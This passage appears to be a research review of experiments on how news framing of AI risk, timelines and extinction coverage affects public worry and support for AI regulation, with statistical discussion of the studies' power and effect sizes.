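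Other researchers have handled inattentive readers differently. In the three survey waves for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), everyone assigned to a message had to keep it on the screen for at least 30 seconds, so nobody was removed for skipping it. This keeps the groups comparable but doesn't ensure that people read the message. Brodeur and colleagues removed the fastest 5% of respondents in each group, including the control group.

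In Battiston and colleagues' survey, people who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and about 59% did so without a mistake. The control group (3,304 people) was larger than any group that read a statement (2,650 to 2,773), perhaps because some readers gave up at the questions.

In *Effects of framing and identity cues in science communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 Germans read a news-style article about a medical chatbot that emphasized either progress or risk. Readers of the progress version trusted AI more than readers of the risk version. The experiment had no group without an article, so it can't show whether one version raised trust or the other lowered it, and it included no questions about policy. Inattention can also be a serious problem in paid online surveys. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone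 who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, but they relaxed that rule before analyzing the data because it would have removed 73.5% of respondents.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen also acknowledge that each of their articles combined many claims, so warnings about jobs alone, or about surveillance alone, might have produced the whole effect. Testing one type of danger against another requires different experiments, such as those that compare extinction with present harms or vary how soon a danger seems likely to arrive.

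### How much readers need to see

Earlier research found much weaker effects. In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues showed 1,936 respondents the single sentence about social progress, the one about Pandora's box, or neither. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 that combined three questions, on developing, funding and banning it. Average support was 2.50 in the control group, 2.59 after the positive sentence and 2.41 after the negative one. Neither group that read a sentence differed significantly from the control group, but the two did differ from each other, by 0.17 standard deviations. According to Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 58% of people who saw no frame supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who saw the positive sentence and 55% of those who saw the negative one.

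Bingaman and colleagues thought the effects were small because people saw only one short sentence, once. The later experiments are consistent with that view. A 400-word article can describe specific harms, and the researchers cite earlier work on nanotechnology suggesting that frames have stronger effects when they describe specific risks to individuals. Hou and colleagues' packet of three alarming articles also moved opinion substantially.

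Differences other than length could also explain the results. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen ran their survey four years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public, and they removed people who skipped the article. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would need to give similar people either a short or a long version of the same message at the same time.

Pictures may add to the effect of a text. Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people images of voice assistants, household robots or film villains. The images had no clear effect on their own, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the positive sentence with Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the negative sentence with the film villains Skynet and Ultron. That gap is about half a standard deviation, but comparing the two most extreme of 16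 groups exaggerates it. Still, illustrating a story about AI risk with a picture of the Terminator may strengthen the warning.

### When readers see both sides

Most experiments on AI news use one-sided messages, but readers often see arguments on both sides, sometimes in the same article. Bingaman and colleagues gave 473 people both of their sentences, in random order. Support in this group averaged 2.55, not significantly different from support among people who saw only one sentence. Each sentence had so little effect on its own that the test couldn't show whether the two canceled each other out.

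Battiston and colleagues' experiment is more informative. Their balanced statement called the future uncertain, combined the hopeful and worrying claims, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. It raised demand for political intervention by 4.0 points. If the hopeful and worrying claims had counted equally, the increase should have been close to 2 points, the midpoint between the effects of the one-sided statements. The warnings seem to have had more effect than the promises, although the balanced statement also proposed its own policies, which may have appealed to people in their own right.

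The effects also depended on people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic, and the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Each statement tended to bring people's views closer together, because it mainly affected those who didn't already share its view.

In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 Americans one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support for the pause was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned that technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply that a pause would threaten large economic and social benefits. Each version went to only about 330 people, so differences of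 less than about seven points could easily be due to chance. At most, the poll suggests that the critics' argument didn't reduce support much.

In a set of informal polls, people's beliefs about catastrophe changed more when arguments for the risk came with counterarguments. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, pollsters asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed them an argument for the risk, and asked again. In the first poll, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. In the main poll of 500 people, which left the counterarguments out, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

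The first poll was tiny, and AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy". Many answers were also hard to interpret. As a control, the pollsters included an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it among the more compelling arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume a warning will still work when an article also quotes someone who disagrees. It doesn't contradict the YouGov result, because people can become less sure a disaster will happen and still want a pause in case it does.

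Some pollsters ask people to weigh precaution against its downsides. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, April 2026) reported that most of 2,702 registered American voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Respondents in seven countries prioritized regulations meant to protect people from AI harms over regulations meant to strengthen innovation. Both results suggest that support for precaution survives when people have to consider its downsides, but they describe existing preferences and don't show how a news story would change them.

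### How long the effects last

According to the review *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), in most studies framing effects outlast the first exposure to a message, but how long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames, as they probably will with AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen measured opinion only in the same survey where people read the articles, as did Bingaman and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues, so their results can't show what readers thought a week later.

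Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again between December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the first survey. They found no significant differences between the groups in demand for political intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any particular policy. If the four groups were about equal in size, the follow-up could probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but not a remnant of two or three points. So most of the effect had disappeared, though some may have remained.

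The researchers offer two reasons. They compare their statements to priming, whose effects tend to fade sooner than those of new information. A lot also happened between the surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. About 40% of the people in the follow-up said they had read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI, which could have pushed their views in any direction.

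The effects of longer and more personal messages fade too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested written conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade participants. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI system's effect on attitudes was still detectable but had fallen to about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a tailored conversation loses most of its effect within months, a single news article probably does too.

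News coverage, however, rarely consists of a single article. Repeated stories might renew the effect before it fades, or readers might get used to them. Bingaman et al. and Brodeur et al. both called for research on repeated exposure. A proper test would send people stories over weeks or months.

Without such tests, it is hard to interpret a poll taken just after a burst of alarming news. YouGov's first poll on the six-month pause, conducted soon after technology leaders published their open letter, found 69% support. The second, later the same month, found 61% support among people who got the same wording. The letter's effect may have been wearing off, but YouGov had also changed the question order and surveyed only US citizens the second time.

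## Does saying a danger is "not yet" here reduce concern?

None of the experiments in the previous section varied when the harm would happen. Many worries about AI concern systems that nobody has built, so the expected date could matter a great deal. In *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer suggests that most people who publicly reject the risk of extinction don't expect human-level AI soon enough to bother thinking about it. If ordinary readers reason the same way, they should worry more about a danger reported as close than about one reported as far off.

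Experiments give only weak support to the idea that saying a danger is "not yet" here reduces concern. In the most direct test, Americans who read that AI would replace workers by 2060 worried more about losing jobs than those who read no forecast, while forecasts for 2026 and 2030 had no clear effect. Researchers have tested only some of the things "not yet" can mean.

### Four messages behind "not yet"

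The headlines below are invented, one for each message.

- **Decades away:** "Machines that outsmart us are 40 years off, say engineers"
- **Beyond today's systems:** "AI agents still too clumsy to escape their makers"
- **No proof so far:** "Review finds no evidence that AI has helped anyone build a bioweapon"
- **Coming soon:** "AI could slip out of human control by 2030, scientists warn"

"Decades away" is a forecast, so nobody can check it yet. "Beyond today's systems" describes the present, so it is easier to check, but a new model could also more easily make it false. Incidents in 2026 mean that some warnings already apply to current systems. Saying a danger is "beyond today's systems" resembles the complaints about poorly performing software that Vicsek and colleagues found in about half of the newspaper articles they read, although a complaint about a faulty product needn't mention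 any larger danger.

"No proof so far" is a claim about evidence, and it can be true of a harm that is already happening but hard to measure. It is also the message that most directly challenges precaution, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out a lack of full certainty as a reason for delay. A reader who accepts that principle could ignore "no proof so far" and still care whether the danger is five or fifty years away.

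"Coming soon" is a warning, even though it concedes that the danger hasn't arrived. Expert forecasts support some of these warnings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Financial losses above $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, as could a million deaths, so the threshold was lower than the word suggests.

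### Why distance might matter

Most research on the timing of risks starts from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. Its central claim is that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. A couple may think about family and commitment two years before their wedding, and about chairs and rain a week before. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, point out that events can also be distant in space, in social connection or in likelihood.

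Applied to AI, the argument is that if a story says people could lose control of AI in the 2060s, readers picture this vaguely, as technology getting out of hand, without a particular hospital or bank in mind. A vague picture makes the danger feel less likely and less personal than a detailed one would, so readers worry less and are therefore less willing to make sacrifices to prevent it. Giving the date as 2028 should have the opposite effects.

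Any of these steps can fail. Readers may not believe the date, or they may believe it but think the harm will happen to somebody else. They may also worry more without wanting any new law.

Describing a danger as distant could make people more willing to support precaution in principle, even if it makes them less worried. According to construal level theory, people tend to judge distant events by general values and potential benefits, and they give practical drawbacks more weight as an event gets closer. Safety is a general value, while delayed products and lost investment are practical drawbacks. It isn't obvious what the theory predicts for a law that takes effect now to prevent harm in 2060, because the law's drawbacks are near and its benefit is distant.

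### Experiments that change the date

*Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* (Choi, 2023) describes an online experiment that varied the time frame of news coverage presenting both the positive and negative sides of AI. According to later researchers, the near-future frame raised perceived risks but not perceived benefits, as one would expect if people give drawbacks more weight when they seem near. This suggests that adding benefits for balance won't necessarily offset the effect of an early date.

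In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) also asked about policy. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace human workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group read no forecast.

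Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for several policies, including universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation. Limits on automation come closest to precaution, since the other two would help people after the harm had happened.

Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss, and they did not raise support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, the forecasts raised concern but did not change policy preferences. Readers of the 2060 forecast may have disagreed about whether a distant date means governments can wait, so their reactions could have canceled out.

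UC Merced, where Menon works, gave a slightly different account in its release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The summary at the top describes workers as slightly more worried by a shorter timeline. Further down, the release reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, and that people given imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant ones. The researchers' abstract matches the later passage, so the summary is probably a loose description of the combined result. All three forecasts may have raised worry a little, with only the 2060 group's increase reaching statistical significance.

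Menon and Zhang's results are good evidence against a large effect of timing, but their experiment could easily have missed a small one. If the four groups were about equal, each had roughly 610 people, and a difference between two of them had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to count as significant. The risk messages in the previous section moved policy views by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment would have detected an effect of that size only a little more than half the time.

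### Why did 2060 worry people?

The 2060 forecast is the closest thing to a tested "decades away" message, because the date was 36 years ahead. It did not reassure people, partly because of the comparison used. The control group read nothing about AI replacing workers, while the 2060 group read that experts expected it to happen. The forecast therefore contained a warning as well as a distant date, and the warning may matter more to someone who had never thought about the subject. A reader who already feared mass unemployment within five years might have found the same forecast comforting, but averages can hide that difference. Because the control group read no forecast, the comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the date.

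Menon and Zhang also suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. They didn't measure credibility, but if people disbelieved the early dates, their own predictions should have changed very little. Consistent with this, respondents who read about rapid AI development predicted automation somewhat sooner, but not by a meaningful amount. This limits what the experiment can show about construal level theory. The 2026 forecast didn't raise worry, but if it didn't make automation feel closer either, that result is weak evidence about how feeling closer would affect worry.

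The public's expectations at the time also fit the credibility explanation. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedes between June and October 2024, and 1,026 people responded, about a quarter of those invited. Only 28.4% thought that AI would lead to machines able to do every job as well as humans, and those who did tended to put it more than 20 years away. Most of these Swedes would have found a forecast for 2026 implausible. However, the survey was Swedish rather than American, and Menon and Zhang's vignettes described something less extreme than machines that could do every job.

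Chance is a third possibility. Even if none of the forecasts had any effect, comparing three groups with one control group would produce at least one significant result about 12% of the time. The 2060 result therefore needs replication before anyone concludes that distant dates frighten people more than near ones.

### When people expect advanced AI

Readers already have expectations about AI when they encounter a forecast, but they seem to hold them loosely. In the Swedish survey, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28.4% expected machines that could match humans at every job. Some respondents apparently expected the first but not the second. They may have been thinking of films, or of systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

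Changing the form of the question can also move the answer by decades. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), 825 American adults forecast when AI would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to feel and perceive the world from its own point of view. Respondents who saw dates and gave probabilities had a median answer of a 60% chance by 2100. Those who saw probabilities and gave dates had a median date of 2075 for a 90% chance. The second format did not allow the answer "never", which probably pulled the dates forward. AI that feels differs from AI that takes jobs or escapes control, but there is no reason to think people hold firmer views about those.

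More recent surveys suggest that the public expects slower progress than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 from the public, 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The public's median forecast for the longest task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 was three hours. Anthropic's Mythos model passed that on 8 May, before the survey closed.

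Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition was demanding, since a system had to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. If it happens, the median expert expected it by 2050. So in the spring of 2026, "decades away" was still a defensible headline for that milestone, but it would have been misleading for many narrower abilities that could also cause harm.

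People also seem to distinguish between what AI will achieve and how it will affect them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in October, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Someone can believe a forecast but exempt their own job from it, and in that case changing the date won't affect their concern much.

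### Making a danger feel close

If dates don't make a danger feel close, a more personal message might. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of losing a job to automation in their own occupation, which changed the levels of taxation and government handouts the workers preferred. Menon and Zhang's vignettes listed many professions and gave everyone the same year, so the contrast suggests that personal relevance may matter more than timing. The studies measured different outcomes, though, and higher taxes would compensate people for automation without restraining it.

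Ashkinaze and colleagues built a system called the As-If Machine, in which a person answers questions about their life and then writes a story with an AI about living through some event. The AI suggests concrete details, which the person can accept or reject. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to research training grants. In another, with 894 participants, it was a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same general topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

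The table shows how much more the personal story affected people than each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Comparison group | Issue feels closer | Supports policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something else | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Read an expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
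| Satellite security | Wrote about something else | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Both issues came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose several times as much for satellite security as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellite security because it divides people less. They had also replaced two weakly responsive questions with seven sliders, so better measurement may explain some of the difference. In the science funding experiment, policy views changed almost only among people who knew little about the subject.

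Nobody knows whether AI risk would behave more like satellites or like science funding. Most people have little direct knowledge of how either AI systems or satellites fail, but they have heard far more about AI. A newspaper also can't do what the As-If Machine does. The nearest equivalent is probably a story about a named person whose bank or hospital stopped working, but that would change the amount of detail as well as how distant the danger seems.

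Climate communicators faced this problem earlier, because many people picture global warming as something that will happen later and to others. People who have lived through extreme weather report stronger belief in climate change. Messages are weaker than experience, and Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the effects of making risks feel closer as inconsistent across attitudes and behavior. Menon and Zhang note that feeling closer to a risk does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

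The climate results are only a loose guide to AI. Climate change is already measurable, so a writer can make it feel closer by describing a flood in the reader's own county. Human extinction has no local example, so the writer can only argue for an earlier date or describe a lesser incident as a sign of the larger danger. Climate opinion is also deeply divided by party, and many climate policies raise costs that people pay directly, while testing AI models mostly burdens companies. Those last two differences could make people easier to persuade on AI than on climate, so the disappointing climate results may not hold for AI.

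### If today's systems can't do it, do people still want rules?

No experiment has tested whether readers respond differently to a warning about AI when it also says that current AI can't cause the harm. Surveys can at least show whether people who think a danger is absent still want protection from it.

The clearest case is a May 2024 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median American saw a 5% chance that any AI system already had subjective experience. Yet 85% agreed that developers should begin implementing safeguards now, and 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems now. Only 40% agreed with regulating once these systems exist or soon will. So most people did not treat the absence of such systems as a reason to do nothing.

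These figures may overstate support for precaution. The item about safeguards didn't specify which risks it meant, so some people could have been thinking about fraud or faulty chatbots. Each respondent rated only seven of the 14 statements, so the percentages don't come from exactly the same people. Neither statement mentioned a drawback. AI researchers, whose median estimate was 1%, were much less keen on immediate regulation (41% agreed and 40% disagreed). The gap between 1% and 5% probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers also know the industry and may distrust regulators.

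An earlier survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), points in the same direction. In it, 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years' time on scales with a midpoint of zero. On average they thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within the decade (−19.8%), but they rated the prospect as risky (42.3%). They rated losing control of AI as more likely (18.1%) and riskier (57.2%). Respondents probably rated extinction as risky because of how bad it would be, not because they expected it. A message about what today's systems can't do gives readers a reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely in the near term, but no reason to think it would be less severe.

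### If there is no proof so far

Researchers have studied doubt about evidence for longer, though not with AI. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, showed 2,247 Americans a one-page news article about research on a threat to farm workers. The threat came from climate change, from labels on genetically modified (GM) food or from vibrating machinery. One version of the article presented the finding without qualification. The others each added a different kind of doubt, in wording that Gustafson and Rice adapted from real newspaper stories:

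- Much is still unknown.
- The size of the effect is somewhere between 5% and 22%.
- Future research may change the finding.
- Some experts disagree.

Respondents noticed the stated doubts. Those who read that much was unknown rated scientists' knowledge of the subject at 2.15 on average, compared with 4.19 among those who saw no qualification. But most of the doubts had no reliable effect on whether readers believed the finding, trusted its source or intended to help the farmers.

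Expert disagreement was the exception. In the climate version, it lowered belief in the finding by 0.20 standard deviations and the source's credibility by 0.25, compared with the unqualified article. In the machinery version, it made the source seem less credible than other kinds of doubt did. For GM food, there was no clear difference.

"Much is still unknown" is the wording closest to "no proof so far". In the climate version of the article, this wording may have weakened readers' intentions to help by about 0.21 standard deviations. But the overall test for that outcome was not significant, and Gustafson and Rice treat the difference as tenuous. Only about 150 people read each version, so effects as small as those in the AI experiments would usually have gone undetected.

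A more basic limit is that every one of these articles reported new evidence of a threat and then qualified it. A headline that there is no evidence of AI causing some harm starts from the opposite position and could reassure people much more. Gustafson and Rice also didn't ask about regulation. The effect of disagreement seems most likely to carry over, since reporters who add "not yet" to a story on AI often do it by quoting an expert who thinks the warning is wrong. Readers might be responding more to the dispute itself than to anything the skeptic said about timing or evidence.

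### What a direct test would look like

Researchers have tested "coming soon" and "decades away" with AI, although they tested the second only as a dated forecast of job losses. The evidence on "no proof so far" comes from other topics, and the evidence on "beyond today's systems" comes from surveys rather than experiments. No experiment appears to have isolated the words "not yet" or "speculative", which a reporter can add to a warning without giving a date or any other information.

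A better experiment would use a short news story in which scientists warn that future AI could escape human control. One group would read only that story. Four other groups would read it, each with a different sentence added, saying that this is decades away, that today's systems can't do it, that nobody has found evidence of it so far, or that it could happen within five years. A sixth group would read the story with only "speculative" added before "risk", and a seventh would read an unrelated story. The important comparisons would be between the plain warning and the altered ones.

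To address the problem Menon and Zhang ran into, the researchers would ask people when they expect the danger to arrive and how much they believe the story. They would then ask separately how likely people think the danger is, how bad they think it would be, how worried they are, and whether they support a specific precaution, such as independent testing before release, even if it delays useful products.

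The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly 11,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That total is close to the size of Battiston and colleagues' survey. Attributing the extra sentence to an academic for half the readers and to a company executive for the other half would show whether the source matters, but it would also halve the number of people in each comparison.

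## Does coverage of extinction risk crowd out concern about present harms?

Many people who call AI extinction speculative or distant want the public to worry about harms that AI already causes, and they think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Researchers can test parts of this distraction hypothesis.

In the largest experiments so far, people who read headlines about extinction generally rated bias, misinformation and job losses as highly as people who read no headlines did. In one study they expected these harms to matter less, but a larger study three weeks later did not find this effect. Extinction stories could also displace other AI stories in the news, or take time that lawmakers and funders would have spent on present harms. The evidence on these effects is thinner and shows little sign of either, but researchers collected most of it for other purposes.

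### How the argument works

The best-known version of the crowding-out argument is a *Nature* editorial from June 2023. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday stories encourage countries to race to build AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and exclude other people.

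Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed existing dangers, including wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. They accused corporate AI labs of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and warned the public and regulators not to fall for it. Bender still held this view three years later, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her accusing the companies of drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

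Other proponents of the crowding-out claim blame different people or think a different problem is being neglected. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarizes an article in which a group of ethicists criticize both the people who forecast distant disasters and the reporters who invite them to speak. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the idea of existential risk mainly distracts people from the growing concentration of computing power in a few companies.

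Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into an explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
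3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

The crowding-out argument is mostly about companies and governments. It needs different premises to apply to newspaper readers. People must have a limited amount of concern, and extinction stories must reduce their concern about AI's present harms rather than, for example, about crime or the price of food. That reduced concern must also lead to less action.

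Calling extinction risk a "distraction" also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. Hanna and Bender think the danger is imaginary, partly because they believe language models cannot reason, a view that has held up poorly. Price and Connelly argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggest commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Someone who accepts this reasoning would consider a modest shift of attention towards extinction an improvement. Experiments on readers cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how large the danger is.

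Neither reply to the critics comes from a neutral party. Price and Connelly have both helped lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

### The finite pool of worry

The hypothesis is based on the "finite pool of worry", which the psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The idea is that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The 2008 recession seemed to confirm this, because people became more doubtful that climate change was real or severe as their economic worries grew.

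COVID-19 allowed a much harder test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at about the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. If people had only a small, fixed capacity for worry, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply. Three of the four measures of its perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a 5-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change is real and caused by people.

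In June 2020, 55% of these respondents called climate change the bigger future threat to the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK itself, the split was almost even. Large protests and the Australian wildfires also drew attention to climate change between the two surveys, which could have hidden some displacement by COVID-19.

The topics people discussed did change. Evensen and colleagues also analyzed about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

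Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence of a finite pool of worry.

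An earlier presentation of this project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), went further and reported that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. Sisco and colleagues called this "worry begets worry". It is the main rival to the finite pool hypothesis, and it predicts that a frightening story about AI will also make readers more worried about AI's other dangers. However, the evidence is correlational, and something else, such as a bad week at work, could raise both worries.

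Not all the evidence points this way. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after controlling for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and major political events. The link weakened over the two years after 2020. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* compared surveys from before the pandemic and from 2022, and found that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk in 2022. But the surveys questioned different people, and the method changed from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

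The findings may conflict partly because researchers measure different things. Tweets show what people chose to write about and how, but someone who posts less anxiously about climate change during a pandemic may still tell a pollster they are as worried as before.

AI differs from these cases because extinction and biased software are both dangers of the same technology. That should make reinforcement more likely, since a reader who learns that engineers could lose control of AI also has a reason to trust a hiring program less. It could also make competition more likely, if people think of AI as having only one main problem.

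### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on AI directly in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, each of whom took part in only one.

| Study | Date | Participants | Outcomes in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
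| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Each study had the same four groups. One group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with the opening text of its story. Another saw five about immediate risks, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of The New York Times.

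Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For capability, they rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. For likelihood, they rated how likely the outcome was within the next ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it happened.

Whichever headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 rated present harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood. They rated the two about the same on impact. The University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that people are much more worried about present risks, but the three questions didn't ask about worry. The ten-year limit also favored present harms, because someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would have had to call it unlikely.

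The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3, both on 5-point scales. This matters for the test because headlines that didn't change beliefs would be unlikely to distract readers from present harms.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted value accounts for how many hypotheses the researchers tested.

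| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
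| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The table contains weak evidence that worries reinforce each other. Six of the seven effects are positive, but only the one from Study 1 is still significant after adjustment, and it comes from the capability question, which did not separate likelihood from severity.

### The drop in Study 2

The exception, in Study 2, is the largest change in the table and deserves attention. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049.

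A plausible explanation is that people judge significance partly by comparison, so a biased hiring program may seem less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The same people rated present harms as 0.36 points more likely, so they could have come to believe that AI will do more everyday damage but that this damage matters less than they had thought. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this explanation.

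Study 3 did not find the drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 with a P value of 0.45, and it is possible to work out from those two numbers how large a drop the study might have missed. For a two-sided test, a P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the amount by which chance typically moves an estimate, so:

standard error = 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

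A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ 0.11 ± 0.29, or about −0.18 to 0.40

A large drop is therefore unlikely, but the study has not shown that the effect is zero, because the interval includes a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.3 as well as zero. If answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is common on a 10-point scale, the fall of 0.18 at the lower end of the interval would be about 0.07 standard deviations. That is roughly half the size of the effects that risk messages had on policy views in earlier experiments. Study 3 is good evidence against displacement as large as those effects, but not against displacement half as large.

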